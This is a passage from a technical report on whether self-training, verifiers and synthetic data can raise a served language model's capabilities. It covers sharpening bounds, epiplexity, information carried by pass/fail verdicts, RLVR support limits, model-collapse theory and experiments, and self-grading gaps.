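where y* is the base model's most probable response. They prove that, for some sets of possible models, any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples of at least the order of

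C · log|Π| / (ε² · (1 + log(C/ε)))

Here C is a cap on the coverage coefficient, |Π| is the number of candidate models, and ε is the share of prompts on which the method may fail. The number of samples needed grows almost in proportion to C. Because C_cov is an average of reciprocals, a few prompts where y* is very unlikely can dominate it. If y* has a probability of one in ten on 99% of prompts and one in a million on the rest, C_cov is about 10,000. Best-of-N training comes close to the lower bound, so no method of this type can do much better in the worst case.

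Huang and colleagues also show that deliberate exploration can avoid the bound. Reinforcement learning that gives a bonus for trying unfamiliar responses can sharpen a model with a number of samples that doesn't depend on C_cov. In one family of simple models, this reduces the number of samples from exponential to polynomial. However, the result requires the best response to be more probable than the runner-up by a fixed margin, and the models to have enough structure that one response provides information about others. The algorithm must also be able to look up the probability of any text. Huang and colleagues call the example "quite stylized", and it doesn't establish how much exploration would help a large language model.

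Their experiments show that some sharpening works in practice. They drew 50 responses per problem from several models and kept the most probable one. This beat ordinary random sampling for every pairing of model and task, but it didn't always beat greedy decoding. On GSM8K it hurt GPT-3.5, because short responses tend to have higher probabilities and leave out the reasoning. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on the selected responses raised its accuracy relative to greedy decoding by 19% on MATH but only 2% on GSM8K. These figures somewhat overstate the gains, since they come from the best point in each training run and from pairings that had already looked promising. In the same experiments, nearly every model wrote at least one correct answer to most problems within 50 attempts, so an outside checker could have selected more correct answers from the same responses.

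This kind of sharpening requires the model's probabilities, which a host can hide from the recipient. If they are hidden, the recipient can instead keep the most frequent answer, which requires only text and generally did better than log-probability in these tests.

### Structure from computation

Sharpening rearranges what a model can already do, which makes DeepMind's AlphaZero hard to explain as sharpening. AlphaZero started from the rules of chess and a short learning algorithm, used no human games, and became far stronger than any human player. Its trained network takes up megabytes, although the rules fit on a page. An observer with unlimited computing power could derive perfect play from the rules, so in the classical sense the network contains almost no information beyond them.

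Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that this shows a flaw in the measure. They propose a different one for observers with limited computing time. Take all programs that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and find the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure that such an observer can learn from it. For P*, the second term measures what still looks random. A string of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than a very short one that treats every outcome as equally likely. An endless repetition of 01 also has almost none, because a very short program predicts it perfectly.

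By this measure, computation can create something to learn. Finzi and colleagues demonstrate it with cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, under three different rules:

| Rule | What the model did | Apparent randomness | Epiplexity |
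|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly learned to predict the row | Low | Low |
| 30 | Made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Kept improving as computation increased | Medium | High |

All three rules are equally short and took the same computation to run, but only rule 54 produced much for a model to learn. How much a model can learn therefore depends heavily on the process that generates the data, and generating more data doesn't guarantee that the model will learn more.

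The explanation for AlphaZero is that knowing the algorithm doesn't tell you what thousands of hours of running it will produce, unless you can run it in your head. Self-play turned consequences of the rules into patterns that a network could store and use. This is plausible, but the mathematics supports it only in part. The theorem that high-epiplexity data exists guarantees only that epiplexity grows with the logarithm of the data's size, which Finzi and colleagues acknowledge is very modest. Their stronger evidence comes from experiments.

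They also warn that epiplexity doesn't guarantee transfer to any particular task. In one experiment they trained models on the same chess games in two formats, with the final board position placed either before or after the moves. Putting the position first made prediction harder and raised the epiplexity. After further training, both kinds of model did about equally well at chess puzzles, but those that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. The extra structure helped with only one of these two chess tasks, and expecting a recipient to improve at biology by training on code would mean relying on transfer between much less closely related subjects.

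Chess also differs from most text in that its rules guarantee that every game AlphaZero plays is legal and has the right winner. Nothing guarantees that a language model's essays on chemistry are correct, so a model trained on them could learn a lot of structure that is wrong but still counts toward epiplexity.

### What a verdict can add

An outside checker changes the inequality itself. If S is the checker's signal, Li and colleagues' bound becomes

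I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t)

The last term is the information about the task that the signal adds to what the weights already contain. Li and colleagues stress that the signal must stay stable and not drift with the model, and they count a frozen judge as an outside signal. However, if the judge is a frozen copy of the base model, everything in the loop still derives from the base model's weights. Freezing the judge can stop the kind of drift they saw, but no later version of the model can hold more information than the base model did.

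The bound also covers hosted access, where a recipient trains its own model (the student) on text from the served model (the teacher). The student can't end up with more information than the two models contained combined. That total may exceed what the teacher contained if the student's earlier training data included something the teacher's lacked. So the inequality doesn't rule out a student overtaking its teacher, even without a checker.

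The information in a pass/fail verdict depends on how predictable it is. If an attempt passes with probability p, one verdict carries at most

h(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits:

| Success rate | Most that one verdict can carry | Most that 1,000 verdicts can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1,000 bits |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 469 bits |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 81 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 bits | 11 bits |
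| 1 in a million | 0.00002 bits | 0.02 bits |

At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a pass carries about 10 bits of information. But 999 out of 1,000 verdicts are failures, and each carries only about 1/700 of a bit because failure is so likely. In the worked example of one training round, the model makes eight attempts at each of 1,000 problems. If the success rates are known beforehand, the 8,000 verdicts carry at most about 3,740 bits in total, which is less than half a kilobyte. Nearly two thirds of this comes from the 300 problems that the model solves half the time.

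An answer key can give a model much more information than a verdict of right or wrong. In a competition such as AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, revealing the answer gives about 10 bits to a model that has no idea what it is, however low the model's success rate. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the model would need verdicts on almost 900 attempts to get as much information. This helps to explain why STaR's hints could get learning started on sums that the model almost never solved.

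The table gives upper bounds, and the actual amount of information can be far lower. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes this point about labels that record which of two responses a person preferred. Such a label can be as unpredictable as a coin toss and still carry almost no information about what the person would prefer on reflection. Verdicts from a faulty checker have the same weakness.

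The extreme case is a reward decided by a coin toss. Mao and colleagues used such rewards to train OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose intermediate versions are public. They compared a version from the end of general pretraining with one from slightly later, after the developers had begun adding more specialised material. Both trained on the same responses with the same random rewards, so neither could learn from the rewards which answers were right. When the responses came from the later version, that version gained 13.7 percentage points, averaged over 16 runs, from a start of 13.5%, while the earlier one gained 2.9. Some of the ability must already have been in the later model, and almost any training in the right format could bring it out. Gains after training with a checker therefore don't prove that the checker's information caused them.

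The same experiments show that a served model's scores can be a poor guide to how much it will gain from further training. Two versions of OLMo-2 each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one version reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

A proof checker is a computer program of modest size, and its verdict on any proof follows from the program and the proof. By the data processing inequality, all its verdicts together contain no more information, in the classical sense, than the program itself. A model therefore gains mostly the results of computation from a proof checker, as with AlphaZero. The bits in the table instead measure information that is new to a model that can't predict the verdicts. The result of a laboratory test depends on facts that may be in no program and no model's weights. To answer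 questions that depend on such facts, a recipient needs the laboratory, because more computation on the served model can't supply them.

### The support argument

Even with a perfect checker, RLVR can't reward a solution that the model never writes. According to a theorem in *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), RLVR therefore can't add to the base model's "support", the set of correct solutions that the model has a nonzero probability of writing. It follows that the trained model's pass@k can't exceed the base model's as k grows without limit.

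They also derived how an ideal update would change the probabilities of solutions within the support. Under a penalty for diverging from the base model, the best policy has the same form as in sharpening, with the checker's verdict in place of the self-reward. Every correct solution becomes more probable by the same factor, so the proportions among correct solutions don't change. On this account, RLVR makes a model more reliable at what it could already do but doesn't discover new solutions.

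Their experiments compared trained models with their base models over thousands of attempts per problem. In the table below, "gained" problems were solved only by the trained model, and "lost" problems only by the base model. Wu and colleagues call these expansion and shrinkage. The most heavily studied case is ProRL, a long reinforcement learning run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Trained model | Attempts per problem (mathematics / other tasks) | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
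|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B | 8,192 / 2,048 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| Nemotron-1 7B | 8,192 / 2,048 | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 8,192 / 2,048 | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1 14B | 4,096 / 1,024 | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus 14B | 4,096 / 1,024 | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 256 / – | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row, though both are few compared with the problems that the two versions both solved. Even if training had changed nothing, chance would produce some gains and losses, in roughly equal numbers. The excess of losses for ProRL is much too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the differences for Phi-4 and OLMo-2.

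Wu and colleagues show in a revised version of the paper that an ideal update makes every correct solution more probable, so it can't lower pass@k for any k. The lost problems must come from how real training departs from that ideal. Real training works from a limited number of samples and changes one set of weights shared by all problems. The losses are therefore a defect of current methods, and better methods might reduce them.

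The revision also corrects the first version's theorem that RLVR always makes a model's output less varied. In its counterexample, a model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 10% of the time, and an update that brings each to 50% makes the output more varied.

### Zero probability and small probability

The support theorem depends on probabilities of exactly zero, which language models don't produce. The last step of the computation, called the softmax, turns the model's scores for all possible tokens into probabilities that are always positive, so the base model's support includes every correct solution. The theorem is true but doesn't rule out any of these solutions, and the revised paper leaves it out.

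The first version had a fallback theorem for solutions whose probability is very small but not zero. It limits how far one update can raise that probability when the model's KL divergence from the base model is still at most δ. The limit is never lower than √(2δ), which is 14% even for a δ of 0.01. A solution that rose from one in a million to 14% would have become easy to find, so the theorem hardly restricts training and doesn't support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that such solutions stay negligible.

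Sampling settings can still give some solutions a probability of exactly zero. Wu and colleagues used a common setting that, at each step, keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 95%, and discards the rest. The model then can't produce a solution that needs a discarded token, however many attempts it gets. Someone with the weights can turn this setting off, but a customer with hosted access can do so only if the host allows it.

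The relevant measure is the combined probability of all the correct solutions to a problem, because any single solution can be extremely unlikely. If a solution has 5,000 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 77%, the whole text has a probability far below one in 10^500. Experiments can estimate the combined probability only roughly. Even 8,192 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of about 1 in 2,700.

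One of the tasks in the paper shows how easily a small probability passes for zero. The model had to colour the 20 points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. The measured share of problems solved was:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 88% |
| 64 | 19% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 41% | 100% |
| 4,096 | 90% | 100% |

The base model also solves nearly all of the problems when given 4,096 attempts, although after one attempt, or even 64, ProRL's success looks like a new ability. On another task, which required a plan for moving boxes, the base model still trailed after 16,384 attempts, having solved 35% of the problems against ProRL's 49%. Formatting may explain part of such a gap. Base models often gave answers in a format that the checker couldn't read, and although Wu and colleagues repaired many of these before scoring, they still list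 better formatting as one possible source of the gains. They also suggest that the base model may perform each step of a task fairly reliably but rarely get all of them right together, and that training could reward the rare attempts in which it does.

The support argument also treats each problem separately, but training on one problem changes the weights the model uses for all the others. Mao and colleagues trained a later version of OLMo-2 on prompts that kept the usual instruction to solve a mathematics problem but replaced the problem with random tokens, and they rewarded its responses at random. Its accuracy on real problems began at 20.5% and reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%. The best-run figure is generous because picking that run requires a test with known answers. Still, none of the training inputs contained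 a real problem, so any gain had to carry over from training on something else.

This kind of carry-over may explain the colouring result. ProRL's training included puzzles from the same collection, and the base model could solve some of the smaller networks on its first attempt. Training on those could have raised its success rate on networks of 20 points until it began to solve some of them too. The experiments don't isolate this effect, but STaR's progress from shorter sums to longer ones followed the same pattern.

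The practical limits are therefore the sampling budget and how much training on easier problems helps with harder ones. A recipient that can only sample from the served model, whether through a host or on its own chips, cannot improve the model's success rates. If it can also train the model, each round of training may make more problems solvable within the same sampling budget, as long as the recipient's checker can recognise the first correct solutions.

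## Theory and experiments on model collapse

One objection to self-training is model collapse, in which models trained on their own output get worse. In 2024 it drew wide press coverage as a threat to AI's supply of training data. Most of the evidence for it comes from loops without a checker, in which each model trains on whatever the previous one wrote.

### Training on unselected output

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the articles, the model generated the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation of the model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and repeated the process. Given a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers,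 the first model generated muddled sentences about church architecture, while the ninth generation's continuation turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The average damage was smaller than this example suggests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined an earlier version of the results and found that perplexity on real articles rose at first, then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, Shumailov and colleagues saw only minor degradation. They also generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so removes unusual text even without retraining. The experiment therefore probably overstates the effect of retraining alone.

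Rare patterns disappear first. If a pattern has probability q, a dataset of M samples will miss it with probability (1 − q)^M. That is about 37% for a pattern expected to appear once and about 1 in 22,000 for one expected to appear ten times. A model that reproduced its training data perfectly would never write the missing pattern again, so losses accumulate over rounds of training. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare patterns early collapse. In late collapse, the output no longer resembles the original data and has usually lost most of its variety. Real networks also introduce errors because they can't represent every distribution exactly and training doesn't find the best fit.

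*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) found similar effects in image generators trained from scratch in each generation. When the generators trained only on earlier generators' pictures of faces, quality and variety both fell, and a cross-hatched pattern became visible within five generations. Adding the original photographs to every training set slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Adding enough new photographs in every generation could stop it.

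In one experiment, drawing only the more typical images from each generator kept handwritten digits legible, but after ten generations little more than one version of each digit remained. Without this restriction, the digits were illegible by then. Selection can therefore preserve quality while speeding up the loss of variety, at least when it favours the model's most probable outputs.

### The simplest case

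A bell curve is enough to show the effect. Draw n samples from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², fit a new normal distribution to them, draw n samples from that one, and repeat. Maximum likelihood, a standard way of fitting, chooses the curve that makes the samples most probable. Its mean is the sample average x̄, and its variance is

σ̂² = (1/n) Σ (x_i − x̄)²

This tends to be too small, because x̄ shifts towards wherever the samples happen to fall. The exact relation is

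Σ (x_i − x̄)² = Σ (x_i − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)²

The first term on the right has an expected value of nσ². An average of n samples has variance σ²/n, so the second term has an expected value of σ². Subtracting and dividing by n gives

E[σ̂²] = (1 − 1/n) σ²

The expected variance is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round. With n = 100, an average of about 37% of the original variance is left after 100 rounds. A few runs with unusually high variance raise that average, and in the median run only about 13% is left.

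The centre of the curve also drifts. In each round, the mean moves by a random amount whose variance is the current variance divided by n. After t rounds, its expected squared distance from the original mean is (1 − (1 − 1/n)^t) σ². In the example, the mean typically ends up about 0.8 original standard deviations from where it started.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias in the variance estimate, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. The expected variance stays constant only because a shrinking fraction of runs have increasingly large variances, and the median variance still falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds. Shumailov and colleagues also prove that the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes entirely from the drifting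 mean, not from the vanishing variance.

This happens more slowly when n, the number of samples per round, is larger. With a million samples per round, 100 rounds reduce the expected variance by only about 0.01%. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) study several standard distributions and conclude that forgetting takes a long time when there are many samples. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate from a similarly simple mathematical model that, with as much data as all public text, people could train trillions of successive models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

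Large datasets do much less to preserve the rarest patterns. A fact that appears once in a dataset of a trillion samples has a 37% chance of being absent from the next dataset of the same size, just like a fact that appears once in a dataset of a thousand. A larger dataset covers rarer facts, but the rarest facts it covers are still at risk of being lost.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

In all these calculations, each round's data replaces the previous round's. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping the data from every round. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each generation write as many new stories as the original set contained. Every model got worse at predicting the original kind of story when the new stories replaced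 the old ones, but when they were added to the old ones, later generations did as well as the first or slightly better.

The kept data was TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, so text from much stronger models kept the training loop stable in place of human writing. A recipient could similarly keep an early batch of the served model's output to stabilize the training of its own weaker model.

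Linear regression shows why keeping the data helps. Here a model predicts a number from d inputs by giving each input a weight. The first model fits its weights to n real examples with random noise of variance σ². It then labels the same inputs, with new noise of the same size, and the next model fits those labels. If only the newest labels are used, every round adds an equal amount of error. After t rounds, the expected squared error is

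t · σ²d / (n − d − 1)

If all the labels stay, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. Its noise therefore moves the weights by 1/i as much, and since the error is squared, it contributes 1/i² as much error. The total is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) · σ²d / (n − d − 1)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, regardless of the number of rounds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered discarding the old data but generating enough in each round to match the size of the accumulated dataset. Each batch then contributes 1/i instead of 1/i², and the total grows slowly but without limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

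| Round | Newest data only, same amount | Newest data only, growing amount | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Keeping the data limits the damage, but in this theory no later model is better than the first. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) likewise distinguishes between stopping the decline in image generators and avoiding it altogether. A recipient trying to surpass the served model needs to do more than prevent decline.

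Keeping all earlier data in the training set may not protect rare cases. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained generators of face images this way, the error still rose slowly. The generated faces continued to vary in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

### Two meanings of "collapse"

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, seem to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues. They argue that collapse generally persists even when real data stays in the mix, and that as little as 1% synthetic data can be enough to cause it. They also study linear regression, but with a single training run on n examples, a share p of which is synthetic. The synthetic labels follow a slightly different rule from the real ones, and c² measures the difference. When n is large compared with d, the error is approximately

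σ²d/n + p²c²

More data reduces the first term but not the second. With σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 1, a synthetic share of 10% creates a floor of 0.01, and the first term falls to that level at 10,000 examples. With a share of 1%, the floor is 0.0001, and the first term reaches it at a million examples. Beyond these sizes, adding more of the same mixture hardly helps.

Dohmatob and colleagues call this collapse because larger training sets stop improving the model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word to mean that the error keeps growing from round to round. The two results are compatible, and the last column of the table shows both. After 100 rounds, the model has 100 times as much data as the first model had. If all of it were real, the error would be about a hundredth of the first model's, but it is 1.63 times the first model's. The 99 extra batches haven't improved the model, though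 the loop hasn't ruined it either.

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph. In one of Alemohammad and colleagues' experiments, the distance between generated and real faces doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted this as collapse because the generators had got worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw it as evidence that keeping old data had prevented collapse, because the decline had stopped. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare cases in practice, but not to decline catastrophically, since developers don't throw away their old data.

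Dohmatob and colleagues' experiments with language models support a weaker claim than their theorem. They trained a small GPT-2 model on children's stories mixed with high-quality stories written by another GPT-2 model. Even moderate amounts of the generated stories slowed the improvement from extra data. They expected performance to plateau eventually, but the experiment mainly shows the slowdown.

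The floor also depends on the synthetic labels being wrong. It disappears when c² = 0, because the synthetic labels then follow the same rule as the real ones. A checker that removes wrong answers therefore addresses the cause of the floor.

### What a checker changes

*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that selecting synthetic data can prevent collapse, and tests this on tasks including news summarization with Llama 2. Its theory concerns yes/no labels with random errors. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes that theory as giving a sharp switch between complete failure and perfect accuracy.

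Even a checker that makes many mistakes can turn a mostly wrong set of labels into a mostly right one. Suppose 40% of a model's labels are right, and a checker accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 labels, 32 right and 24 wrong ones pass. Because most of the remaining labels are right, a learner with enough data can average out the errors if they are random. If the checker instead accepts 60% of the wrong labels, 36 of them pass and the majority is still wrong. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that follow a pattern, and language models often repeat the same mistake.

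Amin and colleagues studied a related case in which the supervision is weak but the filter is reliable. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) cites their work and *Beyond Model Collapse* as evidence that a filtered subset of synthetic data can do much better than unfiltered synthetic data. In some settings, the filtered subset also did better than the full human-written dataset.

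Yi and colleagues study what happens over many rounds when the checker is biased. In their regression model, the checker has its own estimate of the right weights, and it accepts an example if the label is close enough to what that estimate implies. It outputs only whether each example passed. A single round can reduce the model's error because the filter removes bad samples, and generating many samples keeps the noise low. But the filter also pulls the model towards the checker's estimate, and they prove that repeated rounds converge on it. A stricter filter changes how fast the model converges, but not the estimate it converges to.

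A one-number example shows the consequences. The true value is 10, but the checker's estimate is 10.5, and it accepts anything within 1 of that. The model's answers scatter around its current estimate with a standard deviation of 1, and in each round the average of the accepted answers becomes the new estimate. With enough samples for chance not to matter, two models would develop as follows:

| Round | First model's estimate | Error | Second model's estimate | Error |
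|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.00 | 2.00 | 9.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 10.89 | 0.89 | 10.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 10.61 | 0.61 | 10.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 10.53 | 0.53 | 10.47 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 10.51 | 0.51 | 10.49 | 0.49 |

Both models end up at 10.5. The first model improves in every round, mostly in the first round. The second model does best after one round and then loses most of what it gained. If it had started within 0.5 of the truth, further training would eventually have made it worse than it was at the start. A recipient would need an independent test to notice the decline, because the checker rates the model more highly as the model moves towards the checker's bias.

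Yi and colleagues trained a generator on only 500 images of handwritten digits, then retrained it on its own filtered output for 40 rounds. Its digits became about as sharp as those of a generator trained on all 60,000 images in the collection. Without the filter, the digits degraded badly and lost their variety. The large improvement over the base generator therefore depends on a filter that can recognise better digits than the generator can draw.

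Sheen and Zhou study a checker that has access to the true answer and accepts every answer within a distance δ of it. How much this helps depends on how widely the model's answers scatter. If the scatter is much larger than δ, the accepted answers are spread almost evenly around the truth, regardless of the model's bias. If the scatter is much smaller than δ, the model learns little, because either nearly every answer passes or the checker mainly selects questions the model already got right.

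When training updates all the weights, each round multiplies the squared error inherited from the base model by roughly (δ/scatter)⁴, provided the scatter is larger than both δ and the base model's typical error. If the scatter is ten times δ, one round reduces this squared error by a factor of around 10,000, although only about one answer in ten passes the filter. Repeated rounds shrink the inherited error geometrically. It is therefore better for a recipient to sample fairly varied answers, even though it will discard most of them.

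However, a stricter threshold isn't always better. Some fine-tuning methods save compute by updating only part of the model, and errors in the frozen part continue to influence which answers pass. With these methods, tightening the threshold can first lower the total error and then raise it, because fewer accepted answers mean more noise. This could affect recipients that depend on a host's fine-tuning service if the service updates only some of the weights.

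### Why self-training has had mixed results

Researchers who report collapse have mostly used small models, unselected text, and perplexity as the measure, while those who report improvement have mostly used stronger models, carefully designed prompts or filters, and tests of particular skills. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possible explanations for the different results by applying a deliberately simple procedure to strong models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2. In each of three rounds, they had each model generate a billion tokens of general text, then continued its pretraining on that text.

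Neither model improved. The smaller one's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on how much real text it received as a prompt. The larger one's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. This decline is slow, unlike the collapse into repetitive text about jackrabbits, but it shows that a capable base model isn't enough to make unselected output useful for training.

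Another experiment filtered the smaller model's training text for one round, using the model's own perplexity to sort it. Training on the middle third left the average unchanged at 59.9, while the most predictable third lowered it to 59.8 and the least predictable to 59.5. As in the theory of closed loops, the model's own probabilities supplied no new information about what was true.

Real text from the next stage of OLMo-2's pretraining raised the smaller model's score to 60.6 under the same training settings, so the settings alone didn't cause its decline. The comparison is less clear for the larger model, which stayed at 65.3 even with the real text. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when self-training succeeds, the gains probably come from outside intelligence that people build into the procedure. This fits the theory of checkers, but they didn't test an outside checker, so their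 experiment supports only the claim that self-training doesn't produce gains without outside intelligence.

### A recipient with a filter and its old data

A recipient running a filtered loop would avoid most of the conditions that produced severe collapse. It would have no reason to discard its old data, and it could run a handful of rounds instead of a hundred. With the weights and training hardware, it could also restart each round from the served model, as STaR and ReST-EM did from their base models, so errors could pass between rounds only through the data. The recipient probably wouldn't have the served model's original training data, since developers often release weights without it, but it could keep the original weights and generate more text from them.

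Hosted access may not create a recursive training loop, because the recipient trains a separate student and the served model never changes. The served model's mistakes can pass to the student once, but they can't compound unless the student generates training data for its successors.

The result of training then depends on the quality of the checker. In mathematics and programming, an exact checker removes the wrong answers that cause Dohmatob and colleagues' error floor, and in Yi and colleagues' analysis, training with an unbiased checker converges to the truth. An answer key comes close to such a checker for final answers but not for rationales, since a flawed rationale can reach the right answer by luck. In fields where the recipient has to rely on another model's judgment, it may gain a lot in the first round or two and then drift towards the judge's errors. If the served model is its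 own judge, the loop has no outside correction. For general writing with no checker, the closest evidence is the slow decline that Nakamura and colleagues reported.

Even an exact checker doesn't protect variety, because it tests only whether a solution is correct. Suppose 1% of a model's correct solutions to a problem use a rare method, and the recipient keeps ten correct solutions per problem. About 90% of these sets will not include the rare method. If the method works on thousands of problems, the training data will still contain plenty of examples, but a method that suits only a few problems could vanish in one round. RLVR can also narrow a model's answers, but in that case the reward itself favours some correct solutions over others. A recipient can reduce the loss from sampling by keeping more solutions to hard problems and retaining rare ones from earlier rounds. Both take little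 extra work once the checker has approved the solutions.

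## Experiments in which the model grades its own answers

A recipient without an answer key or a program to test answers can still use a model to check them, and the cheapest choice is the served model itself. This closed loop adds no information about the task, but by the sharpening argument it may still bring out ability the model already has, provided the model is better at recognising right answers than at writing them. Several experiments have measured how large this advantage is and how long it lasts.

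### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define the advantage as a difference between two accuracies:

gap(f, g) = accuracy of f's answers after g has filtered them − accuracy of f's answers

The model f writes the answers and the model g checks them. In self-grading, f and g are the same model. In the paper's example, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The model writes five answers, three of which give the correct $10. When it checks them, it accepts two of the correct answers and one of the wrong ones. Accuracy therefore rises from 60% among all five answers to 66.7% among the accepted answers, a gap of 6.7 points, although two of the five verdicts were wrong.

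One round of training on the accepted answers should add roughly this much accuracy. It may appear to add more if training also teaches the model to write answers in the format the test requires.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem from models that had only been pretrained, drawn from seven families and ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The checker judged each answer once, either by labeling it "correct" or "incorrect", by writing out its reasoning and giving a score, or by comparing answers in pairs. The table shows results for the Qwen-2 family on GSM8K when only answers scoring at least 8 out of 10 were kept.

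| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gap, in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

The relative gap is the share of the distance to a perfect score that filtering closes, averaged over problems. With the more stable checking methods, the relative gap grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute. The plain gap showed no such trend, because a model that is already right 80% of the time has less left to gain. The trend in the relative gap was unreliable in models that had also been post-trained, as most deployed models will have been.

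For the smallest Qwen-1.5 model, six of eight checking methods lowered accuracy, and the other two raised it by less than half a point. Song and colleagues say the smallest Qwen-2 and Llama-2 models also gained little or nothing, but their detailed results for those two show mostly gains, of as much as 4.6 points with one method. The threshold for self-improvement is therefore less sharp than they suggest.

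The kind of task mattered as much as the size of the model. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering changed this by at most 0.3 points. A model that lacks a fact can't recognise the right answer any better than it can produce it. On 4×4 sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to 26%, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. A short program can check a sudoku grid without error, but most of the models could not. The particular model therefore has to be able to check the answers, even when the task is easy to check in principle.

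The smallest Qwen-2 model's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 0.6 points when it graded its own answers and by 21.6 points when the largest Qwen-2 model graded them. When the smallest model graded the largest model's answers, the largest model's accuracy fell by 3.1 points. A recipient with hosted access could therefore also use the served model to grade its own weaker model's attempts, then train on whatever passes, so that its own model writes all of the training text. The served model could still grade some attempts wrongly.

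### Why the gains run out

Song and colleagues then repeated the cycle of filtering and training with Qwen-1.5 models. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and this took no more rounds in larger models than in smaller ones. Part of the first round's gain in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models came from better formatting.

Pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, so the models became more accurate on a single attempt while losing some answers that they had previously found only occasionally. To find the cause, Song and colleagues replaced the model's verdicts with true answers, and the loss disappeared. It remained when a much larger model did the grading. The likely explanation is that on some problems a checker approves a wrong answer, and training then concentrates the model's attempts on it. (Pass@k registers only whether some attempt is right, so this test would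 not detect the loss of a rare method that has a common alternative.)

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, try to predict where the gains will stop. They treat training as a process driven by the difference between two quantities. U_s is the model's average uncertainty about a single response, and U_v is its uncertainty about the response it selects as the best of several. Lower uncertainty stands for higher capability. Both fall at rates that depend on the gap G = U_s − U_v:

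dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

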